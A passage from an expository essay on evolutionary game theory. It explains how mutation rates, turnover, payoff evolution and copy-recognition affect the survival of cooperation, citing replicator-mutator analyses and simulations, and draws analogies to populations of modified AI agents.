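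If reciprocators need less than half the population to gain ground, selection favours them when they make up half. A cooperative majority then persists at any mutation rate, and mutation can remove only the defecting equilibrium. In the ten-round game, it does so once μ exceeds about 0.00014. With two-way changes at a rate of 0.04, the population reaches 78% reciprocators from any starting point. One-way changes at the same rate bring cooperation close to collapse.

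If reciprocators must make up more than half of the population to do better than defectors, a high enough mutation rate removes the cooperative equilibrium. With 1.75 expected rounds and s = 1, A is 1.5 and reciprocators must make up two thirds. Once the mutation rate passes about 0.053, their share falls from 81% to about 5%. Lowering the rate to 0.02 restores a stable equilibrium at 96% reciprocators, but only populations that already have at least 69% reach it. The population that fell to 5% drops further, to 2%, because fewer defectors mutate into reciprocators.

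| Game | Share reciprocators need | One-way changes | Equal two-way changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds, s = 0.01 | 5.6% | Cooperation lost above 0.040 | Defection lost above 0.00014 |
| 1.75 rounds, s = 1 | 67% | Cooperation lost above 0.042 | Cooperation lost above 0.053 |

The direction of change and the size of the cooperative basin therefore matter as much as the rate. Strictly one-way change is an extreme case. In the ten-round game with 3% of reciprocators becoming defectors each generation, cooperation recovers from zero if just 0.28% of defectors turn back into reciprocators. The equation is the same whether those defectors change by accident or a developer replaces them. The theory works with any balance between the two directions, so the balance for AI agents needs to be measured.

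Published analyses agree with this where their assumptions match. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Delayed Replicator-Mutator Equation* (Mittal, Mukhopadhyay and Chakraborty, 2021) includes the example of a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by matching the other's choice. Its payoff gap is 2x − 1, the same as for tit-for-tat against always-defect with two expected rounds, so each type needs exactly half the population to do as well as the other. If agents can change at any time, the stable states lie at ½ ± ½√(1 − 4μ) and meet at one half when μ reaches 0.25.

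*Markovian Switching of Mutation Rates in Evolutionary Network Dynamics* (Vlasic, 2020) also covers basins of attraction of unequal size. In a game where matching gives a payoff of 1 and mismatching gives less, there are three equilibria below a critical mutation rate and one above it. The remaining equilibrium is on the side of the type with the larger basin.

These numbers depend on baseline fitness, which is the fitness an agent has apart from its payoff in the game. *On equilibrium properties of the replicator-mutator equation in deterministic and random games* (Duong and Han, 2019) gives exact conditions for games in which fitness equals payoff and two defectors earn zero. An all-defector population then leaves no descendants that could mutate, so it is always an equilibrium, though not always a stable one. When applied to the ten-round game, the conditions make that equilibrium unstable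 only if more than 25% of copies change type, compared with 0.014% in the calculation above. AI agents are probably closer to the version with a baseline, since customers will keep running an agent that gains nothing from other agents.

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) study such games with uncertain payoffs in *On the number of equilibria of the replicator-mutator dynamics*. In stag hunts, the probability that all-defect is unstable and a single mixed state is stable is near zero at low mutation rates and grows as the rate rises.

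### Adding other strategies and incentives

A two-strategy model leaves out the always-cooperators that make tit-for-tat vulnerable. Baek, Yi and Jeong (2017), in *Duality between cooperation and defection in the presence of tit-for-tat*, include them in a model of a very long game where players occasionally make mistakes. They also find that mutation can remove the defecting equilibrium. By their approximate formula, with b = 3, c = 1 and mistakes in 1% of moves, a mutation rate of about 0.0024 is enough. The population then settles at about one third each of always-cooperators, always-defectors and tit-for-tat players.

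In this model, a mutant is equally likely to adopt either of the other two strategies. This rule favours cooperation, because a defector's mutant offspring always cooperate at least conditionally, while only half of a reciprocator's mutant offspring are defectors. Whether mutation favours cooperation therefore depends partly on which strategies the model includes.

Mutation from one cooperative strategy to another can also destroy cooperation. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015), in *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, analyse the same three strategies with mutation in one direction at a time. When tit-for-tat mutates into always-cooperate, their equations imply that defectors take over if more than about 14% of tit-for-tat's offspring mutate. If tit-for-tat also loses 0.2 from its payoff each round for keeping track of its partner, 8% is enough. Fine-tuning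 that makes agents unconditionally helpful to other agents could have a similar effect, even though it doesn't teach any agent to defect.

Lower mutation rates can help cooperation in the same model. Without mutation, defectors eventually take over if tit-for-tat carries any payoff penalty. With a little mutation between any two of the strategies, the population can instead cycle, with defectors rare except in brief spikes. This happens, for example, when 8% of defectors' offspring become always-cooperators and the tit-for-tat penalty is 0.04. The defecting equilibrium can still exist alongside these cycles, so the starting mix of strategies can determine which one the population reaches.

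Toupo and colleagues assume that games never end, so a loss in the first round does not matter. They note that with a finite number of rounds, tit-for-tat and always-defect each have their own basin of attraction, as in the derivation above.

In a public goods game, members of a group choose whether to contribute, and the group shares the multiplied contributions equally. Balabanova and colleagues find that, without incentives, if mutation can turn contributors into non-contributors and vice versa, the only stable state has fewer than half the population contributing. More mutation moves that state closer to one half. For instance, in a five-player game where each contribution is 1 and the total is tripled, about 11% of the population contributes if mutation can happen at any time at a rate of 0.05. Mutation keeps creating these contributors even though selection works against them.

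When an institution rewards contributors or punishes defectors, the effect of mutation can reverse. If the institution's budget is large enough, there is a stable state in which most members contribute, and mutation lowers the share of contributors whether it happens during copying or at other times. For the same budget, punishment leads to a higher share of contributors than reward does. There can be up to four equilibria, and a small change in the mutation rate can make two of them merge and disappear, as in the tit-for-tat game.

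*Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) studies games where an agent's gain from switching actions doesn't depend on what the others do, such as the single-round donation game. Each agent compares its payoff with what the other action would have earned, and sometimes mutates to either action regardless of payoff. Cooperation then changes smoothly with the mutation rates and never collapses. This supports the explanation that the sudden loss of cooperation happens because reciprocators depend on one another.

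Foster and colleagues also let the rate of mutation to cooperation differ from the rate of mutation to defection. Mutation can change which action an agent takes most of the time only if these rates are unequal. Its effect on the level of cooperation depends on the level that selection alone would produce. In their example, agents mutate to cooperation with probability 0.05 and to defection with probability 0.15. An agent that gives up 0.6 to cooperate does so 8.8% of the time, compared with 4.7% without mutation. An agent that gives up only 0.1 cooperates 35% of the time, compared with 38% without mutation.

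### Small and structured populations

These results hold for groups of any size, but the critical rates for tit-for-tat assume an infinite population in which any two members are equally likely to meet. In a finite population with two-way mutation, chance eventually carries the population out of any state, so neither cooperation nor its loss is permanent.

*Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates* (Antal, Nowak and Traulsen, 2008) shows that when mutation is equal in both directions, the type with the larger basin is also more common on average, apart from a correction for small populations. This holds for any mutation rate in a wide class of models. The correction can change which type is more common. With b = 3, c = 1 and 2.2 expected rounds, reciprocators need to make up 42% of an infinite population to gain ground, but they are the more common type only in populations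 of more than 22. When selection is strong and mutation is rare, a population can stay in one state for so long that a collapse may be permanent in practice.

The result no longer holds if mutation rates differ between states. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, give an example with two options. Agents who agree on option 1 earn 8 each, and those who agree on option 2 earn 6. Option 1 is the better reply only if more than 60% choose it, so with equal, very small mutation rates the population spends nearly all its time at option 2. If agents mutate much less often when most of them choose option 1, the population stays there instead. In large populations, this happens as ε approaches zero if the mutation rate is ε when most agents choose option 2 and less than ε^1.5 when most choose option 1. For ε = 0.0001, the second rate must be less than one in a million,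 so halving it from ε would not be enough.

Bergin and Lipman point out that people have little reason to experiment when they already earn the highest possible payoff. Customers may similarly not modify AI agents that work well, which would protect a cooperative state if that state also served the customers.

When agents interact only with neighbours, this protection may not last. Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi prove in *Contagion and State Dependent Mutations* that in such games the less risky option wins under any pattern of mutation rates, provided the population is large enough. In Bergin and Lipman's example, the less risky option is option 2, because it is the better choice for an agent who thinks others are equally likely to pick either one.

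Networks also let cooperators form clusters, where they benefit mainly one another. In *Evolutionary Dynamics Based on Reputation in Networked Populations with Game Transitions* (2025), cooperation collapses when mutation is frequent and has little bias, because mutation creates defectors inside the clusters and breaks them up. Cooperation survives when mutation is rare and strongly biased. The model also includes reputations and changing payoffs, so its results do not isolate the effect of the network.

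AI populations also differ in that one update can change many agents at once. Suppose three base models each supply a third of the population in the 1.75-round game with two-way changes at a rate of 0.02. About 96% of agents are reciprocators, and cooperation can recover only if at least 69% are. If an update to one base model turns all its copies into defectors, the share of reciprocators falls to about 64% and cooperation collapses, even though the usual modification rate is well below the critical rate.

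## What simulations find at low, medium and high mutation rates

The critical rates for tit-for-tat came from models with two or three strategies. In simulations, mutation can produce a far wider range of strategies, and researchers can vary mutation, turnover and memory separately. Most of these simulations produce more cooperation at moderate mutation rates than at high ones. In some, very rare mutation also leads to defection.

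### From cooperation to defection

Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical dynamics in the evolution of stochastic strategies*, simulated 1,024 players on a 32 by 32 grid whose opposite edges join up. Each player's five genes are its probabilities of cooperating on the first move with a new partner and after CC, CD, DC and DD. Every gene starts at 0.5, so the first players choose at random.

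In each update, every player plays one move with each of its eight neighbours. Two cooperators score 3 each, and two defectors score 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator scores 0. A randomly chosen fraction r of the players, called the turnover rate, then dies, and offspring fill the empty places. The parent is a neighbour of the empty place in the spatial version, but can come from anywhere on the grid in the well-mixed version. Players with higher total scores are more likely to reproduce, and each gene of an offspring has a probability μ of changing to a random value between 0 and 1.

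Runs lasted 500,000 updates, with up to 80 runs for each setting. At the end of a run, the researchers picked a player at random and traced its ancestors back to the start. They measured how often both players cooperated (CC) and how often both defected (DD) along this line of descent, left out the early part, and calculated

m = (CC − DD) / (CC + DD).

The measure is 1 if mutual defection never happens, −1 if mutual cooperation never happens, and 0 if they are equally common.

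With 1% turnover, m is positive at low mutation rates and turns negative above about μ = 2.5% in the spatial version and 1.5% in the well-mixed one. These rates are per gene, and any of five genes can change, so when μ is small, the share of offspring that differ from their parents is nearly five times μ.

| Rate per gene | Offspring with a change | Spatial version | Well-mixed version |
|---|---|---|---|
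| 0.5% | 2.5% | Cooperation | Cooperation |
| 1.5% | 7% | Cooperation | Near the switch |
| 2.5% | 12% | Near the switch | Defection |
| 5% | 22% | Defection | Defection |
| 50% | 92% | Random drift | Random drift |

The typical player in a cooperative spatial population cooperates 99% of the time after mutual cooperation, but only 23% of the time after its partner exploits it. In the well-mixed version, at a mutation rate of 5%, the typical player cooperates 46% of the time after mutual cooperation and 5% of the time after mutual defection. Tit-for-tat and the other strategies with no random element never appeared on a line of descent.

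As μ approaches 50%, selection can no longer preserve any strategy, much as at Eigen's error threshold, although the change is gradual because there are so few genes. Random strategies produce as much mutual cooperation as mutual defection, so m returns to about zero. The switch to defection happens at a mutation rate at least 20 times lower. Between these two rates, inheritance is still fairly reliable and selection still works, but it favours defectors. Cooperation can therefore disappear at mutation rates far below those at which a population loses its ability to pass on traits.

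### Unpredictable partners, turnover and memory

Iliopoulos and colleagues attribute the switch to uncertainty about partners. A cooperator gives up a sure gain hoping that its partner will cooperate too, which makes sense only if the partner's past moves are a good guide to its next one. When mutation is rare, a player's neighbours are mostly relatives with nearly the same strategy, and its own genes have adapted to that strategy. Mutation makes relatives differ, so players can rely less on what worked before, and defection becomes the safer choice.

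Higher turnover also switches populations from cooperation to defection. With 1% turnover, two neighbours play about 50 rounds before one of them dies, but with 10% turnover they play only about five. A newcomer counts as a stranger even if its genes are identical to its predecessor's. Fast copying can therefore damage cooperation even when most copies are unmodified, if they replace agents that others already know. AI agents could avoid some of this damage if a replacement took over its predecessor's records and its partners treated it as the same agent.

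Longer memory has the opposite effect. Players who remember the last two rounds need 21 genes, and they keep cooperating with more mutations per offspring than players who remember one. But they don't necessarily tolerate more mutations per gene, since they have about four times as many genes. When each gene could only be 0 or 1, the critical rate rose to about 10% per gene, partly because half of all random changes to such a gene leave it as it was.

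These results fit the explanation but don't show that unpredictability is the cause. A mutation in the gene for CC, which sets the probability of cooperating after both players cooperated, replaces a value near 1 with one that averages 0.5. Mutants therefore break up mutual cooperation whether or not their partners can predict the change. Short games also weaken reciprocity even among agents that never change.

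When Iliopoulos and colleagues repeatedly raised and lowered the mutation rate during a run, cooperation returned soon after each reduction. Populations that started from 16 different strategies also ended up at the same one. Cooperative strategies keep reappearing in this model because a mutated gene can take any value. In the model with one-way changes, lowering the rate could not bring reciprocators back once they had died out. AI developers could not count on cooperation returning unless some modifications made agents more cooperative, or they reintroduced cooperative agents themselves.

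### Why moderate mutation can help

Tkadlec and colleagues explored much lower rates as well as very high ones. In their main simulations, a strategy consists of two probabilities of cooperating, one for after the partner cooperates and one for after it defects. Every player can revise its strategy in each generation, and a mutation replaces both probabilities at once.

When every revision is a mutation, half of all moves are cooperative. As the mutation rate falls, cooperation first drops towards zero, then jumps to almost 100% at a rate of around 0.1. It is highest near 0.01 and falls back towards zero near 0.0001. Tkadlec and colleagues call the first dip the "valley" and the high part after it the "hump".

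In a population of 100, the best mutation rates were 0.01 to 0.03 for these strategies, and 0.03 to 0.05 for strategies that also respond to the player's own last move. At these rates, cooperation was common even when the benefit b was barely greater than the cost c. When mutation was very rare, cooperation was uncommon unless b was more than twice c.

A model with only three strategies reproduces the valley and the hump. The strategies are always-defect, always-cooperate and a generous tit-for-tat that forgives one defection in ten. The benefit is 1, the cost is 0.7 and the population is 100.

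When all choices are random, each strategy makes up about a third of the population. Always-defect then earns an average of 0.37 per round, generous tit-for-tat 0.18 and always-cooperate −0.03. A little selection therefore makes always-defect more common, which produces the valley.

At mutation rates between about 2.5% and 6%, selection is strong enough to keep inefficient strategies rare, but all three strategies are usually present. Most players use generous tit-for-tat, and about 90% of moves are cooperative. At rates below about 0.4%, almost all players defect almost all the time.

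The low-rate result follows from how easily each strategy can invade the others. Among defectors, generous tit-for-tat must make up roughly a quarter of the population before it earns more than always-defect. If mutants arrive one at a time, only about one in 220,000 generous mutants spreads that far and takes over, according to the formula Tkadlec and colleagues use. Cooperation ends much more easily, through the same drift towards always-cooperators that undermines tit-for-tat. One in 100 always-cooperating mutants replaces the generous players by chance, and a single defector is then almost certain to replace the always-cooperators.

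More frequent mutation changes both stages. At a rate of 3%, about one new generous player appears in every generation, so several can be present at once and chance can raise their share to a quarter of the population. Mutation also keeps producing a few defectors in a cooperative population. These defectors exploit always-cooperators far more than they exploit generous players, so selection removes always-cooperators before they become common.

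Tkadlec and colleagues checked this explanation by replacing always-cooperate with a second copy of always-defect. Two thirds of mutants were then defectors, but cooperation stayed high whenever the mutation rate was low enough. So the danger at low rates comes mainly from unconditional cooperators. Toupo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with equations in which defectors took over when tit-for-tat mutated too often into always-cooperate.

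These figures are long-run averages, which a population can take a very long time to reach when mutation is rare. At a mutation rate of 0.0001, a population of 100 generous players would last about 30,000 generations before always-cooperators took over, while a population of defectors would need tens of millions of generations to escape defection. With no mutation, a population of generous players does not change. Rare modification therefore endangers cooperation only slowly among AI agents that start out cooperative, but it also makes recovery very slow once a population has turned to defection.

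Variation can help cooperation even if it is not passed on to offspring. In another set of simulations, players sometimes used a random strategy instead of the one they had inherited. This also helped cooperation when mutation was rare, although usually less than mutation did. Agents with identical weights can vary in this way if they run under different instructions or choose some of their actions at random.

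### Comparing the two studies

A mutation rate of 5% leads to defection in the simulations of Iliopoulos and colleagues, but falls within the best range that Tkadlec and colleagues report for strategies of the same kind. Most of this apparent disagreement arises because the two studies define the rate differently. Iliopoulos and colleagues use a rate per gene, so 5% changes 22% of offspring, while Tkadlec and colleagues use the share of revisions that replace the entire strategy.

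The results are close when measured by the share of offspring changed. Iliopoulos and colleagues found cooperation at a 0.5% mutation rate, which changes 2.5% of offspring, just under the second study's best range of 3% to 5%. In the Iliopoulos simulations, agents switch to defection when 7% to 12% of offspring change, while Tkadlec and colleagues found a sudden rise in cooperation at around 10%.

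This agreement is only approximate. A mutation in the first study usually alters only one gene, so it is a smaller change than a mutation in the second. Players in the second study often keep their old strategy when they revise, so the mutation rate per revision is lower than the rate per copy. Pairs in the second study also play forever, whereas pairs in the first play about 50 rounds at 1% turnover.

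Both studies also find the same sequence as mutation falls from its maximum, with random behaviour first, then defection, then cooperation. The valley corresponds to the defecting populations of Iliopoulos and colleagues. Only Tkadlec and colleagues find defection again at the lowest rates. The lowest rate that Iliopoulos and colleagues show is 0.1% per gene, which still changes 0.5% of offspring and may be too high for that effect. Tkadlec and colleagues suggest that some earlier researchers missed the benefit of mutation because they chose payoffs that favour cooperation even when mutation is rare.

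The rate at which AI agents are modified thus means little unless we also know how large the modifications are. Fine-tuning 5% of copies to forgive slightly more or less often is a much smaller change than giving 5% of copies a new system prompt that replaces their whole way of dealing with others.

### Larger populations, reputation and groups

Nowak finds that when populations are large and selection is strong, cooperation is almost complete across a wide range of mutation rates, then declines sharply at very high rates. With 500 or 1,000 players, the average time that a population stays cooperative holds steady or increases as mutation becomes more frequent, until the rate is very high. Mutation can therefore prolong cooperation as well as help populations escape from defection.

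The mutation rate that best supports cooperation depends on the model. *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (2024) adds players who help those with good reputations and players who help anyone after receiving help. Cooperation between players who respond to their partners' past behaviour is strongest at a mutation rate of 0.1, about ten times the best rate in the simpler simulations. At much higher or lower rates, only about half of all moves are cooperative. Cooperative populations also last longest at the intermediate rate.

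Mutation can also help cooperation in groups. Eriksson and Lindgren, in *Cooperation driven by mutations in multi-person Prisoner's Dilemma*, study players who cooperate if enough others in their group do, with the required number ranging from one upward. Other players always cooperate or always defect. In groups of six, raising the mutation rate from 0.00001 to 0.001 enlarged the range of payoffs that led to high cooperation.

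Earlier theory treated each mutation as an isolated event. It predicted that, for most payoffs, a mixture of defectors and one type of conditional cooperator would be stable, and that larger groups would cooperate less. Eriksson and Lindgren found that for some payoffs, selection returns the population to this mixture so slowly that new mutants arrive before it gets there. This happens for more payoffs in larger groups, so even a mutation rate of one in ten million affected the outcome in those groups.

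In some of these populations, cooperators dominate for a long time while mutation slowly changes the mix of strategies, then defectors invade for a short period and the cycle repeats. The length of a cycle is roughly inversely proportional to the mutation rate. However, Eriksson and Lindgren's groups stay together indefinitely, and large groups need long games to defend themselves against defectors, so high turnover could remove this benefit.

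### Cooperation that exploits the partner

A higher cooperation rate does not always mean that agents help each other more. In *When and How Does Mutation-Generated Variation Promote the Evolution of Cooperation?*, Spichtig and Egas (2019) study games with a fixed number of rounds. Without mutation, always-defect wins these games. Nobody can retaliate after the last round, so defecting pays in that round, and then by the same reasoning in each earlier one.

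Mutation has a direct and an indirect effect. The direct effect is what an agent gains or loses from meeting new mutants. The indirect effect comes from meeting the mutants' unmodified descendants, after selection has changed how common each type is.

Whether the direct effect favours cooperation depends on which mutants are possible. If every strategy plays tit-for-tat for some number of rounds and then defects, cooperating with new mutants can be worthwhile because many of them cooperate in return. But if mutation is equally likely to produce any deterministic strategy, the mutants' average behaviour doesn't depend on what their partner does, so always-defect earns more from them than any other strategy. Spichtig and Egas argue that several earlier findings of cooperation through mutation relied on a limited choice of strategies.

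One simulation included all 128 strategies for a three-round game. With a payoff of 1 for mutual defection, the strategy of always defecting dominated at every mutation rate. The share of cooperative moves was only 1.5% when 1% of offspring were mutants, and rose to 18% when 10% were mutants.

When the payoff for mutual defection was just 0.05, mutation rates of 0.0001 and 0.001 produced cycles in which a strategy that cooperates in the first round and defects in every later round became common, reaching 54% of the population in one run. This strategy benefits from defectors that cooperate only after the other player has. It gives up 0.05 in the first round but can gain 4.95 in a later one, so it can invade a population of defectors if more than about 1% of them respond this way.

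Cooperation and the average payoff both rise during these invasions, but mutual cooperation is rarer than it would be if players' choices were independent. Spichtig and Egas call this exploitative cooperation, as opposed to genuine cooperation, in which players help each other. AI agents could similarly offer a small favour to agents trained to reciprocate and then take advantage of the response, which would look like an improvement to an observer who counted only cooperative acts.

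This criticism only partly applies to Tkadlec and colleagues. In their simulations too, always-defect does better than tit-for-tat against new mutants, earning b/2 per round on average compared with (b − c)/2. Mutation must therefore help cooperation indirectly, by letting reciprocators survive long enough, and in large enough numbers, to meet one another. But the resulting cooperation is genuine, since most players use generous tit-for-tat and cooperate with each other. The main difference is that their games have no known last round.

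### Mutation in response to defectors

Mutation in these simulations is mostly random. In *Stabilizing unconditional cooperation*, Pal, Lambert and Nowak (2025) instead study mutation that responds to a threat. A single defector could easily take over their population of always-cooperators. When a defector appears, the always-cooperators begin to have some offspring with a different strategy, and they stop once the defectors are gone.

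Of the 16 deterministic memory-one strategies, tit-for-tat was the best at saving a population of 100 from defectors. It defeats defectors but earns no more than always-cooperators once only those two strategies remain, so the always-cooperators can recover. An intermediate mutation rate worked best. Defectors won when the rate was too low, and tit-for-tat permanently replaced the always-cooperators when it was too high. Waiting until there were 25 defectors before starting mutation gave worse results, and some replacement strategies made a defector takeover more likely than no mutation at all.

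For an infinite population, Pal and colleagues analyse a version in which always-cooperators turn into tit-for-tat at a constant rate. The rate that leaves the most always-cooperators is

μ = b[1 − √(1 + c²/(b − c)²)] + c²/(b − c).

With b = 5 and c = 1, this is about 0.096. The population then settles at 78% always-cooperators and 22% tit-for-tat players, with no defectors. At lower rates some defectors remain, and at higher rates tit-for-tat replaces more of the always-cooperators. This result depends on changing agents in a particular direction rather than at random. An AI developer could make such changes, for instance by giving agents stricter instructions when others begin to exploit them.

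### Errors in play

Agents can also make mistakes without any change in strategy. Two tit-for-tat players who occasionally make mistakes spend equal time in all four combinations of moves, so they earn only half as much as constant cooperators. In *A Mutation Threshold for Cooperative Takeover*, Champagne-Ruel and Charbonneau (2022) study what happens when players inherit their error rates.

In one simulation, always-cooperate, always-defect and tit-for-tat players occupy a 128 by 128 grid. Neighbours play each other for 2,000 rounds, and then a copy of the highest-scoring player among each cell's occupant and neighbours fills that cell. The copy inherits the winner's strategy unchanged, along with its error rate, which mutation can raise or lower.

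When the typical starting error rate was one move in 10,000, more frequent mutation helped tit-for-tat. It took over the entire grid once the mutation rate exceeded about 0.01 and persisted until the rate exceeded about 0.8. Mutation produced tit-for-tat players who made fewer mistakes, and selection favoured them. This matters in a long game, because two players who each err once in 1,000 moves make an average of four mistakes in 2,000 rounds, but only 0.4 if they err once in 10,000. Tit-for-tat did not take over when players had random partners from the whole grid instead of fixed neighbours.

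The limit of 0.8 is much higher than the limits in other simulations, probably because mutation here never turns a cooperator into a defector. Champagne-Ruel and Charbonneau show that frequent mutation can be harmless, or even useful, when it affects how reliably an agent carries out its strategy, rather than the strategy itself, and selection favours reliability.

### When payoffs evolve too

Cooperation can collapse even when mutations are so rare that each one spreads or disappears before the next arrives. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, simulated populations of 100 with memory-one strategies, starting from a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. As long as only strategies could mutate, cooperation dominated. They then let the payoffs mutate as well, with the benefit B and cost C tied together by

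B = 1.25C + 1.75.

A mutant with a larger benefit from cooperation (B) therefore also has a larger cost (C). Most players cooperate at first, so selection favours mutations that increase B − C, the payoff from mutual cooperation. But these mutations also reduce B/C, which determines how well cooperation resists defectors. If B rises to 10, C rises to 6.6. The payoff from mutual cooperation then rises from 2 to 3.4, but B/C falls from 3 to about 1.5.

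Stewart and Plotkin calculate which strategies can resist every possible invader when selection is strong. Write p_CD for the probability of cooperating after CD, and so on. A strategy that always continues mutual cooperation is resistant if

p_DC < (B/C)(1 − p_CD) and p_DD < (B/C − 1)(1 − p_CD).

At the starting payoffs, 71% of such strategies meet both conditions, but at B = 10 only 22% do. Over the same range, the share of resistant strategies among those that always continue mutual defection rises from 13% to 29%. Defectors eventually took over in the simulations, and average payoffs often fell even though mutual cooperation would have paid more than ever.

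Slower change did not prevent the collapse. It still happened when payoff mutations were 1,000 times rarer than strategy mutations, and when each strategy mutation was small. The outcome depended on how benefits and costs changed together:

| How payoffs can change | Result |
|---|---|
| Benefits and costs rise together, benefits faster | Cooperation collapses |
| Benefits rise, costs stay fixed | Cooperation survives |
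| Benefits and costs move together, costs faster | Both shrink, mutual cooperation pays more, and cooperation spreads |
| Each player's mutations set its partner's costs | Cooperation collapses |
| Each player's mutations set its partner's benefits | Cooperation spreads, but pays less |

In another version, mutations could also let an exploited cooperator recover part of the benefit it had lost. Cooperation collapsed again, but the game then stopped being a prisoner's dilemma because cooperating became the better reply to a defector. Most populations ended up with players who alternated between cooperating and defecting.

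AI agents could face the same problem if developers adapted them to larger joint projects, where cooperation is worth more but each agent must also commit more computing time before its partner delivers. Even if the agents' strategies were exact copies of ones that cooperated well on small tasks, defection could spread because the tasks had changed. Keeping the modification rate low would not prevent this, but developers could reduce the risk by having agents commit less computing time up front as cooperation became more valuable.

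## Cooperation that depends on recognising a copy

An agent that reciprocates learns about its partner only from the partner's past moves, which takes time and starts again with every new partner. AI agents may be able to skip this step. If an agent can tell that its partner is a copy of itself, it knows how the partner will behave, and the two can cooperate from the first move. But modifying either agent can then end cooperation by making the two unrecognisable to each other, even if both are still willing to cooperate.

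### How much help must reach other helpers

Suppose that agents of one type pay c to give a partner b, and that a share p of their help goes to agents of the same type. For each act of help, the type as a whole pays c and gets back pb, so it gains only if

p > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, more than a third of the help must reach other helpers. To outcompete defectors living among them, helpers must also keep those defectors from receiving the same help.

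Several theories of cooperation lead to this condition and differ mainly in what p stands for. In kin selection, where animals help their relatives, p is relatedness, which is one half for full siblings. In models of reputation, it is the probability of knowing how a partner has treated others. In repeated games, it is the probability that the partner will return a favour. *The Good, the Bad and the Discriminator* (Brandt and Sigmund, 2005) shows that a mixture of tit-for-tat players and always-cooperators resists defectors if tit-for-tat's share of the population, multiplied by the probability of another round, is at least c/b. Always-cooperators don't count towards this because they help whether or not anyone helps them.

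Agents could also decide whom to help by ancestry. Take a lineage, meaning an agent together with all its descendants, in which every unchanged agent helps every other member. Each new copy has a probability μ of being changed, and changed agents and their descendants never help anyone. If changed and unchanged agents multiply equally fast, a share (1 − μ)^t of the lineage is still unchanged after t generations. Helping pays until that share falls to c/b, which happens after

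t = ln(b/c) / [−ln(1 − μ)]

generations.

| Modification rate | Generations if b/c = 3 | Generations if b/c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,098 | 2,301 |
| 0.01 | 109 | 229 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 21 |

Cutting the modification rate to a tenth allows about ten times as many generations, while raising b/c from 3 to 10 only doubles the number.

These figures are upper limits, because changed members receive as much help as unchanged ones but give none, and so multiply faster than unchanged ones. If b = 3, c = 1 and each unit of payoff adds 0.01 to a baseline fitness of 1, the 109 generations at μ = 0.01 fall to about 80.

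The number of generations between an agent and the original depends on how agents are copied, not on how many there are. If a developer makes a million copies directly from a stored original, each copy is one generation away from it. But if agents copy themselves and their copies do the same, the population can soon be dozens of generations away.

An agent could instead help only exact copies of itself. All its help would then reach other helpers, so helping would be worthwhile at any modification rate. But as exact copies became rarer, the agent would find fewer partners and gain less from cooperation.

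### Molecules that help only identical partners

Obermayer and Frey (2009), in *Escalation of error catastrophe for enzymatic self-replicators*, modelled a population that follows the narrower rule. Its members are RNA molecules like those that may have preceded living cells. Most of a molecule's L sites give it a working structure, and the rest form a recognition region. Two working molecules help each other replicate only if their recognition regions are identical.

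Obermayer and Frey (2010), in *Error thresholds for self- and cross-specific enzymatic replication*, analyse a simpler version without the structural sites. Suppose that every molecule copies itself at rate 1, and that molecules of one type, with share x, gain an extra γx from helping one another. If a copy is free of errors with probability Q, the type's share stops changing when

(1 + γx)Q = 1 + γx².

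The left side is the rate at which a member of the type produces intact copies, and the right side is the average copying rate of the population. A positive solution exists only if

Q ≥ 2(√(1 + γ) − 1) / γ.

When the help rate γ is very large, this is close to 2/√γ, and the highest tolerable error rate per site is about ln γ / (2L). Eigen's formula gives about ln γ / L for a type with a fixed advantage of that size. Mutual help tolerates only half the error rate because errors reduce both the number of intact copies and the number of partners able to help them. The fraction is lower for smaller values of γ, and is about a third when γ = 10.

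The loss is also sudden. For γ = 10 and 32 sites, the favoured type's share of the population is:

| Error rate per site | Fixed advantage | Mutual help |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 70% | 68% |
| 0.02 | 48% | 41% |
| 0.0235 | 41% | 27% |
| 0.024 | 41% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 11% | 0% |

As with tit-for-tat under one-way changes, fewer helpers means less help for those that remain, so their numbers fall further.

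The 2009 model, which includes the structural sites, shows how cooperation can fail while the rest of the inherited information survives. In its main example, a molecule has 24 structural sites and 8 recognition sites. Molecules with the right structure copy five times as fast as others even without help, and γ is again 10. According to the model's equations, mutual help survives up to an error rate of about 0.023, and the right structure survives up to about 0.067. At the lower rate, the share of molecules that get help from identical partners drops from about 21% to zero, while the share with the right structure falls only from 49% to 47%. Nearly half of all molecules could still help an identical partner, but identical partners are now too rare to sustain cooperation.

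The structure lasts longer than mutual help because its advantage doesn't depend on how many other molecules have it, and because errors in the recognition region don't damage it. The order reverses if help is valuable enough, which in this example means γ above roughly 260.

For AI agents, the structure corresponds to their abilities and values, and the recognition region corresponds to whatever they check to identify a copy. This might be a version number or a checksum, which is a short code computed from a file's contents that changes when any part of the file changes. Frequent small updates could change these identifiers and so end cooperation among agents whose values have not changed.

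Mutual help can return if the error rate is low enough. Obermayer and Frey simulated 1,000 molecules with the right structure but random recognition regions, at an error rate of 0.005. One recognition region became slightly more common by chance, which brought its carriers more help, and it took over, though any of the others could have done so. If AI agents recovered cooperation this way, it would depend on an arbitrary new mark, and agents that still had the old one would be outsiders.

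Recognition need not be exact. Obermayer and Frey also considered a case where help declines gradually as two recognition regions differ at more sites. Even a weak preference for similar partners kept the population clustered around one sequence. Stricter recognition kept the population closer together, which allowed a longer recognition region. Since a longer region can distinguish more kinds of partner, tolerating near copies reduces how many kinds can be distinguished.

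A hypercycle is a ring of different molecules in which each helps the next one copy. Eigen and Schuster proposed it as a way around the limit on length, because several short molecules can together hold more information than one. In Obermayer and Frey's model, however, a ring of n members tolerates an error rate of only about ln(γ/n) / (2L) when γ is large. Splitting a 64-site sequence into two of 32 sites doubles the tolerable error rate, but dependence on mutual help then halves it. In rings of more than four members, the number of each molecule also swings widely, so chance can eliminate one member at a low point and break the ring. A group of specialised AI agents could be fragile in the same way if each stayed in use only because of another's work.

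### Programs that read each other's code

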